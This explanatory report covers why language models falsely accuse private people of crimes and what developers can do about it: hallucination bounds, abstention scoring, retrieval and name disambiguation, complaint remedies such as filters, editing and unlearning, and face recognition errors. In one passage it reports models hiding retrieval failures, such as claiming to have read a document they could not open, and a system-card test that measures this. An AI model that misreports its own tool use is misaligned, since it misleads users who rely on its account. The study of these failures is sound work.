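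A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. That text may repeat the facts of a politician's career across thousands of pages, while a private person's life may appear on only one page, such as an obituary or a local news report, or on none.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this difference to derive a lower bound on errors. They consider arbitrary facts, mainly birthdays, which a model can't work out from patterns in the rest of the text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

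The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. A naturalist who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Likewise, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many more it lacks. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating that text, which states birthdays confidently, so the model also produces confident dates for people whose birthdays it never saw. With at least 99% probability,

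error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, is miscalibration, or how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in the text. For birthdays, m is 364, so 2/m is about half a percentage point. With a billion examples, the next term is also about half a point. So if s is 20%, a well-calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 19%.

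Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound that left out users' questions and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

Convictions also differ from birthdays because most people have none, and a model can learn that "none" is usually the right answer. The bound therefore doesn't imply that a model will invent crimes for 20% of private people.

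The risk of a false accusation grows when a question assumes wrongdoing. Volokh asked for at least five examples of harassment by professors, and Riehl asked for the accusations in a lawsuit. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and entities and found average hallucination rates as high as 86.7% in some cases. Even leading models failed to abstain, especially when the question presumed that the thing was real. A user who asks what an innocent man went to prison for is making the same kind of presumption.

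### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

After pretraining, developers train chatbots to decline some questions they can't answer. Researchers studied how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, by tracing its features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features that push the model toward saying it can't answer were active by default when a user asked a question, but features for familiar people and topics suppressed them.

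Claude gave Michael Jordan's sport, for example, but declined to give one for "Michael Batkin", a name it did not recognize. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, Claude made up a sport for Batkin.

The mechanism can also fail on its own. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model lacked the answer. This evidence comes from one model, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal levels to change an answer, so the mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

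If other models work similarly, people who are completely unknown have some protection, and people who are slightly known face more risk. The names of Turley, Bernklau and Walters had all appeared in public writing before chatbots falsely accused them, though nobody has traced those errors inside the models. A private person may also share a name with someone the model recognizes. The model can then answer instead of refusing, and draw on facts about the other person.

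### How sure should a model be?

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is not sure enough. Cossio describes a mathematical argument that every language model must hallucinate on some questions. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise responding "I don't know". Such a system would be much less useful than a chatbot, but it shows that a model doesn't have to guess when asked about a crime.

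The usual tests of language models encourage guessing, though. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where the instructions state the confidence threshold t. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

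p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% confident expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence it expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer.

A model that abstains more often can avoid many errors while still giving almost as many correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 24% and 22%.

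Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real-world harm, because harm depends on the question, the product and its users. That is a good reason not to set a separate penalty for every question, but accusations of crime are a recognizable category, and a false one can do severe harm.

The hypothetical figures from the earlier negligence example give a rough idea of the right threshold. A false accusation caused an average loss of $5,000 and a true report was worth $3 to the reader, so the penalty should be about 1,667 times the reward, which makes t about 99.94%. If a true report is instead worth $500 because it saves a family from hiring a dishonest caregiver, the ratio falls to 10 and t falls to about 91%.

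A model seldom has information about how much is at stake for the person asking. When it abstains, it can still give that person instructions for searching court records. It therefore seems a reasonable default for a model to state that a private person committed a crime only when the probability that the claim is true is at least 99%.

It is hard to verify that a model's accusations are rarely false. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are false, a developer must check about 300 accusations and find no false ones. For a limit of 0.1%, the developer must check about 3,000. The model's own confidence is therefore a weak basis for an accusation, and requiring evidence from a document is safer.

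### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and having the model answer from them. The model then depends less on what it learned in training, and citations let readers check the answer.

OpenAI measured the effect in 2025 with FActScore, a test that asks for biographies and checks their individual claims. The figures below come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

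| Model | Error rate without web search | Error rate with web search |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Search removed about three quarters or more of the errors. But small error rates add up over a long answer. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a biography with 30 claims has a 26% chance of at least one error. Many such errors would be trivial, but a test that only counts wrong claims gives a mistaken graduation year the same weight as a falsely reported criminal conviction.

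Kalai and colleagues warn that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. A model may also hide a retrieval failure, as ChatGPT did when it claimed to have read the document at Riehl's link. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for similar behavior, in which OpenAI disables the search tool and counts how often the model's final message does not disclose that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra.

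A search can also find accurate pages about the wrong person. Suppose a user asks about Brian Lee, the imaginary plumber in Dayton, Ohio, and the tool retrieves two pages:

- A trade directory states that Brian Lee has run a plumbing business in Dayton since 2009.
- A court report states that Brian Lee, 61, received a four-year sentence in 2015 for robbing a jewelry shop in Toledo.

Both pages are accurate, but they describe different men. The model combines them and falsely answers that Brian Lee is a Dayton plumber who was sentenced to four years for robbery. It cites both pages, so the answer looks well researched. The model invented only the connection between the two men, much as Google's AI Overviews did with the Munich publishers.

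Pronouns add to the risk because a retrieved passage may say only that "he" went to prison. In *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that working out who or what such words refer to improved both retrieval and answers, and that smaller models gained more in question answering. This can keep a model from attaching "he" to the wrong person on one page, but it doesn't establish whether the Brian Lee in the directory is the Brian Lee in the court report.

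### Checking each claim against its source

A claim checker splits an answer into short statements and compares each with the cited page. An output filter can then remove any statement the page does not support. This should catch an accusation with an invented source, like the false one against Turley, because no article exists to support it. It should also catch an accusation that cites a real page where the accused person is never mentioned.

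The same checker could easily approve the false answer about Lee. It would split the answer into two claims, that Brian Lee is a Dayton plumber and that Brian Lee received a prison sentence for robbery. The directory supports the first, and the court report supports the second. To find the error, the checker also has to check the implied claim that both pages describe the same man.

It also has to compare the strength of each allegation with what the source supports. A report that someone was arrested does not support a statement that they committed the crime, and an old report of a conviction may leave out a successful appeal.

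Developers can look for guesses, without consulting sources, by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement like this is a useful sign that the model may be guessing. Repeating the question is less likely to reveal that a model has wrongly combined information from two web pages, because its search may return the same pages every time and lead to the same false answer.

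The negligence example used a hypothetical figure of 60% for the share of false accusations its filter stopped. No published study appears to have measured how many false accusations a working product stops by checking claims.

### Separating people with the same name

A system can compare dates, places and occupations before it combines two pages. If the directory gives the plumber's year of birth as 1984, he cannot be the man who was 61 in 2015. One firm conflict like this is enough reason not to combine the pages.

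A match proves much less. Suppose a court report describes a robber called Brian Lee, and he is equally likely to be any of the 2,000 men in the United States with that name. Four of them live in Dayton, 1 in 200 is a plumber, and any two have a 1 in 50 chance of sharing a birth year. The table shows how the probability that the robber is a particular Brian Lee, a plumber in Dayton, rises as more details in the report match him.

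| Details that match | Chance that it is the same man |
|---|---:|
| Name | 0.05% |
| Name and city | 25% |
| Name, city and birth year | About 94% |
| Name, city, birth year and occupation | Above 99.9% |

These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a shared name and city are poor evidence. Only the last row passes a 99% threshold. Many web pages leave out a person's age or occupation, so a careful system would often have to abstain.

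Models can struggle to tell whether similar names belong to the same person, even when they have other information. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku made this judgment for 372 pairs of author names. Each pair shared a surname, a first initial and at least two coauthors, and the models also saw journals and paper titles. They agreed on only 157 pairs (42%), and both were unsure about 96 of those. Sonnet judged 117 pairs to be the same person when Haiku did not, and the researchers held those merges back. A product that relied on Sonnet alone might have accepted them.

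In interviews for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), some companies said it can also be hard to tell whether two entries in their own records refer to the same entity or just have similar names.

Giving the model a way to express doubt helps. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark of personal names in sources on the Mongol world, has models divide their confidence among "same", "different" and "ambiguous", and takes the option with the most confidence as the answer. This rule works for a history test but is too lenient for an accusation, because a model could treat two people as one with only 40% confidence if it gave 30% to each of the other options. A product could instead require at least 99% for "same" before linking anyone to a crime.

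Other systems store people, places and relationships in a graph, so the model retrieves facts already linked to a particular person. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a search for Paul Walker that returned birthplaces in both England and Australia, probably because the documents described different men. Its system, HyGRAG, uses the graph to filter out unrelated people.

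A graph can also preserve a mistake. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), people evaluated merges in knowledge bases built from language models. One example involves two members of Italy's Gonzaga family who lived about a century apart. If a system wrongly merged the entries for a private person and a criminal in this way, every later answer that used the merged entry could repeat the false accusation.

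### Stricter rules for allegations of crime

A developer can combine these checks and apply them strictly only when an answer accuses somebody. Before stating that a private person committed a crime or other serious misconduct, the system could require three things:

- A retrieved page makes the allegation itself and names the person.
- Enough details match to rule out a namesake.
- The answer keeps the source's distinction between an accusation, a charge and a conviction.

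If any of these is missing, the system would leave out the allegation. Checking only accusations also takes less work than checking every sentence, and it affects fewer ordinary answers.

The system first has to recognize an accusation. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an attempt to detect defamatory offenses under German criminal law, divides this into steps that determine whether a statement has an identifiable target, whether it disparages that target, and whether it is mainly a factual claim or a value judgment. A system could use similar steps to decide when to apply the stricter checks. Recognizing an accusation doesn't establish whether it is true, so the system still needs the sources.

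A filter that looks for a named person next to a crime can fail to recognize the name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that models overlook some human names that look like something else. The study concerned software that protects private information, but an accusation filter would have the same weakness, and people with unusual or ambiguous names would get less protection. The filter could also miss an answer that insinuates a crime without naming one, for example by remarking that a treasurer left just before the money disappeared.

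Strict rules will also block some true reports. For example, a local conviction may appear on only one short page that gives no age or occupation. The system could show the passage with a link and add that it may be about someone else. This is better than a confident summary, but it could still harm the Dayton plumber if the passage appeared under his business's name. Developers need to count both the false accusations that the rules let through and the true reports that they block.

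### What benchmarks measure

OpenAI used to report results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Techzine reported that GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19% on this test in early 2025, and that the later o3 made more claims overall and so produced more correct and more incorrect ones.

In the hallucination section of the September 2026 GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations instead of PersonQA. Users had flagged factual errors in these conversations, and OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use.

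This test is closer to real use than a quiz, but it depends on users noticing errors. An employer who believes a false accusation against an applicant has no reason to flag it. The published results also don't separate accusations from other mistakes.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. One wrong answer cancels one correct answer, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. The newest version, Artificial Analysis' v1.1, dates from October 2026. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46.

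The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. A 4% rate does not mean that 4% of the model's answers were wrong, because the calculation leaves out correct answers.

Going by the published scores, Fable answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 5% for Carbon, which was right on about 59%. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the penalty for t = 0.9, Carbon would score roughly 18 per 100 questions and Fable roughly −130. The models did not answer under that rule, and telling them to be more careful might change both results. Still, a developer that chose a model for its accuracy alone could get many more confident falsehoods.

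AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics, but has no category for private people. FActScore tests what models write about people, but only those with Wikipedia pages, whose lives are easier to check. PhantomBench tests whether models recognize that something does not exist, which is a different problem from falsely accusing a real person.

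None of these benchmarks reports how often models falsely accuse private people of crimes, or what models do when a search returns someone else's conviction. A test for such mix-ups would give models accurate pages about two people with the same name, then count how often they make a false accusation and how often they withhold a true conviction.

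## What can a company do about one person's name after a complaint?

Someone who complains to an AI company usually wants its model to stop repeating one falsehood about one person. The company can block words in the answer, add a correction to the model's input, or change the model's weights.

| Remedy | How it works | Speed | What it misses | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a name | Stops any answer containing the name | Fastest | Descriptions and other spellings | Everyone with that name, and anyone asking about them |
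| Filter on a name and an allegation | Stops only answers that link the two | Fast | Rewordings and new allegations | A namesake who really did it |
| Correction the model reads | Adds the true facts to its instructions or retrieved text | Fast | Answers that ignore the correction | Users, who wait longer for answers |
| Model editing | Alters the weights behind one fact | Slower, because the whole model needs retesting | Many rewordings and follow-up questions | Potentially every user |
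| Unlearning | Trains the model to lose selected information | Slowest | Indirect questions | People and subjects close to the target |

### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It would start an answer, then delete the text and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that typing the name anywhere in a question also ended the chat. The same thing happened with the names Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* added David Faber and Brian Hood to the list.

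OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name and removed the block. The other names still stopped the chatbot, and a spokesman declined to discuss individual cases, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI probably blocked Turley's and Hood's names because both men had publicly objected to false accusations by ChatGPT. But it had not blocked the name of Mark Walters, whose lawsuit was still pending.

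Many users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild had asked for the block. ZME Science reported that he denied it and that ChatGPT would discuss him freely as "David de Rothschild". The filter therefore failed to cover the man users thought it protected, while it blocked answers about every other David Mayer, including a historian.

These blocks also hid true information. The block on Hood's name hid his whistleblowing along with the false bribery claim. A user who pasted in a long document that mentioned Turley once would have lost the whole conversation.

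In 2023 the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data after ChatGPT falsely told people he was dead. OpenAI responded with what Hanff took to be a filter on his name. He considered this inadequate and demanded that the company delete its models. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, also find such filters inadequate, arguing that they block both too much and too little because the information stays in the model and users can phrase a question in endless ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it an open legal question whether a filter can satisfy the duty of accuracy in data protection law.

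A name filter still makes sense as an emergency measure. When Copilot was giving out Bernklau's home address along with false claims that he had abused children, blocking all answers about him for a few days would have done little harm by comparison.

### Blocking one allegation

A narrower filter blocks only answers that connect the person with the reported falsehood. For Brian Lee, the imaginary Dayton plumber, it would block the false claim that he robbed a jewelry shop but still let the chatbot give his business address. The filter has to recognize rewordings such as "held up a jeweler", and it won't catch a new false accusation, such as fraud. It also has to allow true reports about the other Brian Lee, who did rob the shop. Details from the complaint, such as the plumber's city and age, can help the company distinguish the two men.

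The company can also replace the blocked sentence with an explanation, as Microsoft eventually did for Bernklau. An explanation is more useful than an error message, but it can spread the accusation further. Someone who asks only about Bernklau's journalism doesn't need to read that he is not a child abuser, so the explanation should appear only when the user's question or the model's draft answer raises the allegation.

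### Giving the model a correction to read

A company can include corrections about particular people in the instructions it adds to every conversation. This works for a handful of names, but for thousands it is more practical to store the corrections separately and retrieve each one only when a question concerns the person it covers.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple retrieval method of this kind, called SCR, with methods that change a model's weights. The researchers gave a small reasoning model a long series of factual corrections. With SCR, the model correctly answered 90% of questions about the corrected facts, even when the questions were reworded. With AlphaEdit, the best of the weight-changing methods in that test, it answered 46% correctly, and 35% after rewording. On questions that required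 reasoning from the new fact, it scored 45% with SCR and 8% with AlphaEdit. SCR makes answers slower, since the model has to search and read more text each time.

These were ordinary facts. A correction about an accusation also mentions the accusation, and a model may repeat it. In 2023, Bing repeated the false harassment accusation against Turley while citing the column in which he denied it. A correction for the plumber should therefore say plainly who he is and that the court report describes another man. The company should then test whether the model follows the correction.

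Correcting the original web page can help a system that searches the web, but the correction may never reach a model's training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), a study of EU laws, internet standards and retracted scientific papers, notes that when a collector copies a text as first published, the correction is missing unless the collector adds it. A newspaper's correction of a crime report could be missing from training data for the same reason.

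### Editing what the model has stored

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Developers of these methods have reported success rates of around 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured 38.5% when they corrected answers one at a time and tested the model as people would use it. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut off its answer at the right length, which hid later mistakes. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

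Questions about an accusation are especially hard for an edited model because they tend to repeat the accusation. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), the editing method MEMIT succeeded 90.9% of the time when the question stood alone, but only 46.4% when the preceding text mentioned the old answer. An employer who asks "Wasn't he convicted of bribery?" also mentions the old answer.

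Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for the side effects. A model represents text as a point in a space with thousands of directions, and its representations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit moves the representation by c along a direction, the relative disturbance is

R = √n × c/σ

where n is the number of text samples used to measure the variation and σ (a singular value) indicates how strongly those samples vary in that direction. When σ is tiny, even a small edit is a large disturbance. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the same movement is about 40 million times larger, relative to normal variation, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. The researchers present this as a hypothesis that further tests could refute. It fits their finding that most of the editing methods they tested collapsed after many edits.

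A company that edits a model might not notice the damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and editing method. Three of the five edited models fell to the level of random guessing on a general knowledge test, although every edit still appeared successful. A gentler method left general knowledge intact but made the model worse at judging which retrieved documents to believe. Editing could therefore weaken retrieval, which has so far had better results than editing.

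People would also probably request far more than a thousand edits. Binns and Edwards note that Google handled about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of Europe's "right to be forgotten".

### Making the model forget

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected training data without retraining the model from scratch. When a model makes a false accusation, it is often unclear which data to remove. No article accused Turley of harassment, so there was no document to unlearn. The falsehoods about Bernklau stemmed from his own accurate court reports, and removing those would erase true information about other people's crimes.

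Unlearning can also remove facts that the model should keep. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) trained a small model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget 256 of the occupations while keeping the majors. With RMU, a widely used older method, accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%. With their new method, PINT, it stayed at 97%, and accuracy on the forgotten occupations was little better than guessing. This is progress toward removing one claim about a person while keeping the rest.

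But a model that has forgotten a fact may still make up an answer. In another test, the model originally answered that a fictitious author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. After PINT, it answered that they were an actor and a professor of literature. The researchers regard this as normal, because a model that had never been trained on the author would also guess. But if a model had falsely accused someone of robbery, its new answer might accuse them of another crime.

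Unlearning can also fail when a question describes a person without naming them. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) used three unlearning methods to make the model Qwen3-8B forget Elon Musk. They then asked it multiple-choice questions of this kind about him, all of which it had answered correctly before. It still got 58% to 69% right, and his name appeared in its written reasoning at least 89% of the time. For less famous people, models rarely produced the name but still answered 60% to 90% of such questions correctly. A Llama model forgot more about Musk, but its accuracy on related people and subjects fell to 52% or lower.

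A company that has to act on a complaint this month should use a narrow filter and a correction that the system retrieves when asked about the person. Model editing and unlearning suit a planned update better, because the company can then test the whole model before releasing it.

### Withdrawing the model

Google removed Gemma, an open-weight model, from one of its websites after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained about a false accusation. Blackburn (2025) wrote to the company's chief executive on October 30, 2025, that Gemma, when asked about rape accusations against her, had falsely answered that a state trooper accused her of a relationship involving non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign. She wrote that no such accusation or trooper existed and that her campaign was in 1998. The links Gemma supplied led to error pages and unrelated articles.

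Google announced the next day that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. It said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, and that it had never intended the model to be used that way. VentureBeat reported that developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface.

In a follow-up letter, Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She also reported that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google knew how to prevent the harm. The response to one question is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it is a reason to ask which of Gemini's safeguards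 Gemma lacked.

She is right about the weights, because Google doesn't control the copies people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. By April 2026, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, according to TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License*.

The older Gemma license let Google end a user's right to the model. Google then had a legal claim against anyone who kept using it, but could not delete their copy. Gemma 4, released in April 2026 and also available in AI Studio, has a standard open-source license that does not let Google end that right, as The Register's *Google battles Chinese open-weights models with Gemma 4* (2026) explains. Safeguards against false accusations in open models therefore have to be added before release or by the businesses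 that run the models.

### Where people can complain

OpenAI's online privacy portal includes the option "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". This option may cover inaccurate, excessive or irrelevant information, according to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. OpenAI typically asks for a government ID or other proof of identity, according to BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI weighs each request against the public's interest in the information and doesn't guarantee removal.

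In 2024, OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests worldwide and fully or partly completed 75,560 of them. These totals cover requests about any personal data, which can include a user's own account details. They don't show how many people complained of a false accusation or whether the accusation stopped.

People can send Google a legal complaint through its general *Report Content for Legal Reasons* page by choosing the product, then the reason, and filling in a form. Having a form doesn't ensure a careful review. Google rejected the Aachen doctor's complaint the same day he made it.

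Google also has a process for people whose likeness appears in AI-generated images or videos. They must verify their identity with a selfie. The process is open only to adults with a personal Google account in certain regions, and they can't use it to request removal of illegal content.

### What a workable procedure needs

An identity check stops strangers from changing what an AI system says about someone, but it should not require an account with the company. A lawyer or a parent should be able to complain on someone's behalf. The company also needs enough detail, such as a year of birth, to distinguish the person from others with the same name, and should use that detail only for this purpose.

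The complaint also needs evidence. Nobody can easily prove that they have never committed a crime, so the company should start with what it can check itself. It can see whether the cited pages exist, name the complainant and support the allegation. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can ask for a court record or a sworn statement.

The company then has to test the system many times, because one answer without the false accusation proves little. If a chatbot repeats the accusation in 5% of its answers, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in any of 20 independent tests. The company would need 59 such tests in a row without the accusation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

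Testers should also vary the questions, using the name alone, the name with a town or job, a description without the name, and a leading question that assumes guilt. They should test in other languages and with web search on and off. Because a falsehood can return, as the one about Bernklau did, the company should keep the tests and repeat them whenever it changes the model or the search system.

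A serious accusation can do harm within days, so the company should block it temporarily as soon as a complaint looks plausible. It could then take up to a month, the usual limit for answering a request under the GDPR, to investigate and give a written decision. A different employee should hear any appeal. Namesakes, journalists and other users should be able to appeal too, since a block can hide information they have good reason to want.

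### People who want to bury the truth

People with real criminal convictions can use the same forms, and a company may find it easier to block an answer than to investigate. Users who ask later won't know that anything is missing, so nobody is likely to complain about a wrongful block.

This danger is greatest with name filters, which can hide a person's entire public record. A filter limited to one allegation hides much less. If a reliable source supports the allegation, the company should keep it available, and quote and link to the source. A person who thinks the source is wrong should first ask its publisher for a correction. If the evidence is unclear, the chatbot can decline to repeat the allegation.

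Outsiders also need some way to notice abuse. According to Google's *About Lumen*, Google sends many of the legal removal requests it receives to Lumen, a public database, with the web addresses and the explanation given. That works less well for chatbots, because a false answer often has no web address, and publishing the full complaint would put the accusation next to the person's name on another page that a model could retrieve. Companies could instead publish the complaints without names, along with how many they accepted and rejected, and let independent auditors inspect a sample of the full files.

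## What goes wrong when software names a person from a picture?

The filters and complaint forms described so far start with a name. When software has to identify someone from a picture, the name is uncertain, and a wrong one can result in a false accusation against the person named.

Software can lead to the wrong name in three ways. Police mostly use one-to-many search, which compares a face with those in a database. Other people may upload the picture to a chatbot, which has no such database and guesses. An image generator can also invent the part of a face that a mask hides, and people then look for a real person who resembles the generated face.

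A chatbot that accepts images may have learned famous faces from captioned photographs in its training data. To name anyone else, it has to rely on clues such as a badge, a caption or the location. Suppose a photograph shows police leading a man away from a van marked "Brian Lee Plumbing". A chatbot could name the man as Brian Lee when he is actually a thief whom Lee caught breaking into the van. It gives no other candidates or confidence score, so the user has little reason to doubt the answer. After the December 2025 shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, Grok wrongly identified a photograph of Ahmed al Ahmed, who had disarmed one of the attackers, as showing an Israeli hostage. Some developers train their chatbots to refuse requests to name people in photographs.

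### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A face search begins with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. The software converts the face into a numerical code, called a template, and compares it with the template of every photograph in the database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the operator sees a list of the highest-scoring candidates. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes these steps in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a pending suit by Robert Dillon, a Florida man. The ACLU represents several people whom police arrested after false matches.

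Operators can set a threshold, a minimum similarity score below which the software returns nobody. In *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these systems, recommends thresholds for uses such as boarding aircraft, where staff seldom step in. NIST considers a ranked list without a threshold appropriate for police investigations, where people review the most similar faces. Because such a list always contains somebody, it will contain only innocent people if the offender's photograph isn't in the database.

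NIST warns that the scores are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale. An officer who sees "93%" may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the candidate is 93% likely to be the offender.

False matches depend heavily on the software's match threshold. In an ACLU test, Amazon's Rekognition software incorrectly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80% and that police should use 99%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The ACLU answered that a dangerous default with little guidance was itself a problem.

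### Why most candidates can be innocent

Suppose a database holds N photographs and the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f. The offender is in the database with probability q, and if so, the search finds them with probability h. The share of candidates who are correct is then about

q × h / (q × h + N × f)

If a face recognition system makes one false match per million comparisons, a search of 10 million faces returns about 10 false candidates. If the offender is in the database half the time, and the search finds them in 95% of those cases, it also returns an average of 0.475 correct candidates. Roughly 1 in 22 of the candidates returned (0.475 out of 10.475) is therefore the offender.

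The next table changes one of these hypothetical figures at a time.

| Change to the example | False candidates per search | Share of candidates who are correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 1 in 22 |
| The offender is certainly in the database | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| A blurry picture halves the chance of finding the offender, to 47.5% | 10 | 1 in 43 |
| The database has 38.5 million photographs | 38.5 | 1 in 82 |
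| False matches are ten times rarer | 1 | 1 in 3 |

The fourth figure is the size of Florida's police face database in 2022, according to Dillon's complaint.

The 1 in 22 is an average over the whole list, and a candidate near the top should be more likely to be the right person than one near the bottom. Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, guessed that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from Robert Williams's suit against the city, quotes him. Craig had not measured the rate, but his figure is close to the one in the example.

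A very good system with a very good photograph does far better. The Federation of American Scientists reports a NIST test that used a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots and a strict threshold. The best system returned a false match in 0.3% of searches and missed the right person in 0.05%. If false matches grew in proportion to the database, about 2% of searches of 10 million faces would return one. If the offender were in the database in half of those searches, about 96% of matches would be correct. A face search can therefore be accurate, but this depends heavily on a clear photograph and a strict threshold, and police working from a shop camera often have neither.

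### How error rates vary

As of March 30, 2026, the best system in NIST's tests missed a true match between two mugshots about once in 500 attempts, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. Misses rose to about one in 30 when the photographs came from visas and an unattended kiosk, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kiosk pictures are still much better than most surveillance footage. NIST has no comparable collection of crime-scene images with known identities, so nobody can give a reliable error rate for the pictures that matter most here.

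Better cameras would solve only part of the problem. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor photographs mainly cause misses, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. False matches occur even between excellent photographs, because the software rates some different people's faces as similar. The rate of false matches differs by age, sex and race, and a possible cause of these differences is training data with too few faces from one group.

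False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. The top system in March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The Federation of American Scientists found that, across the ten best systems, false matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men.

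Ratios for narrow groups are noisy, and some apparent errors may come from photographs filed under the wrong name. NIST also uses country of birth as a stand-in for race. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation's researchers that the gap between racial groups is closer to 1.5 times in practice.

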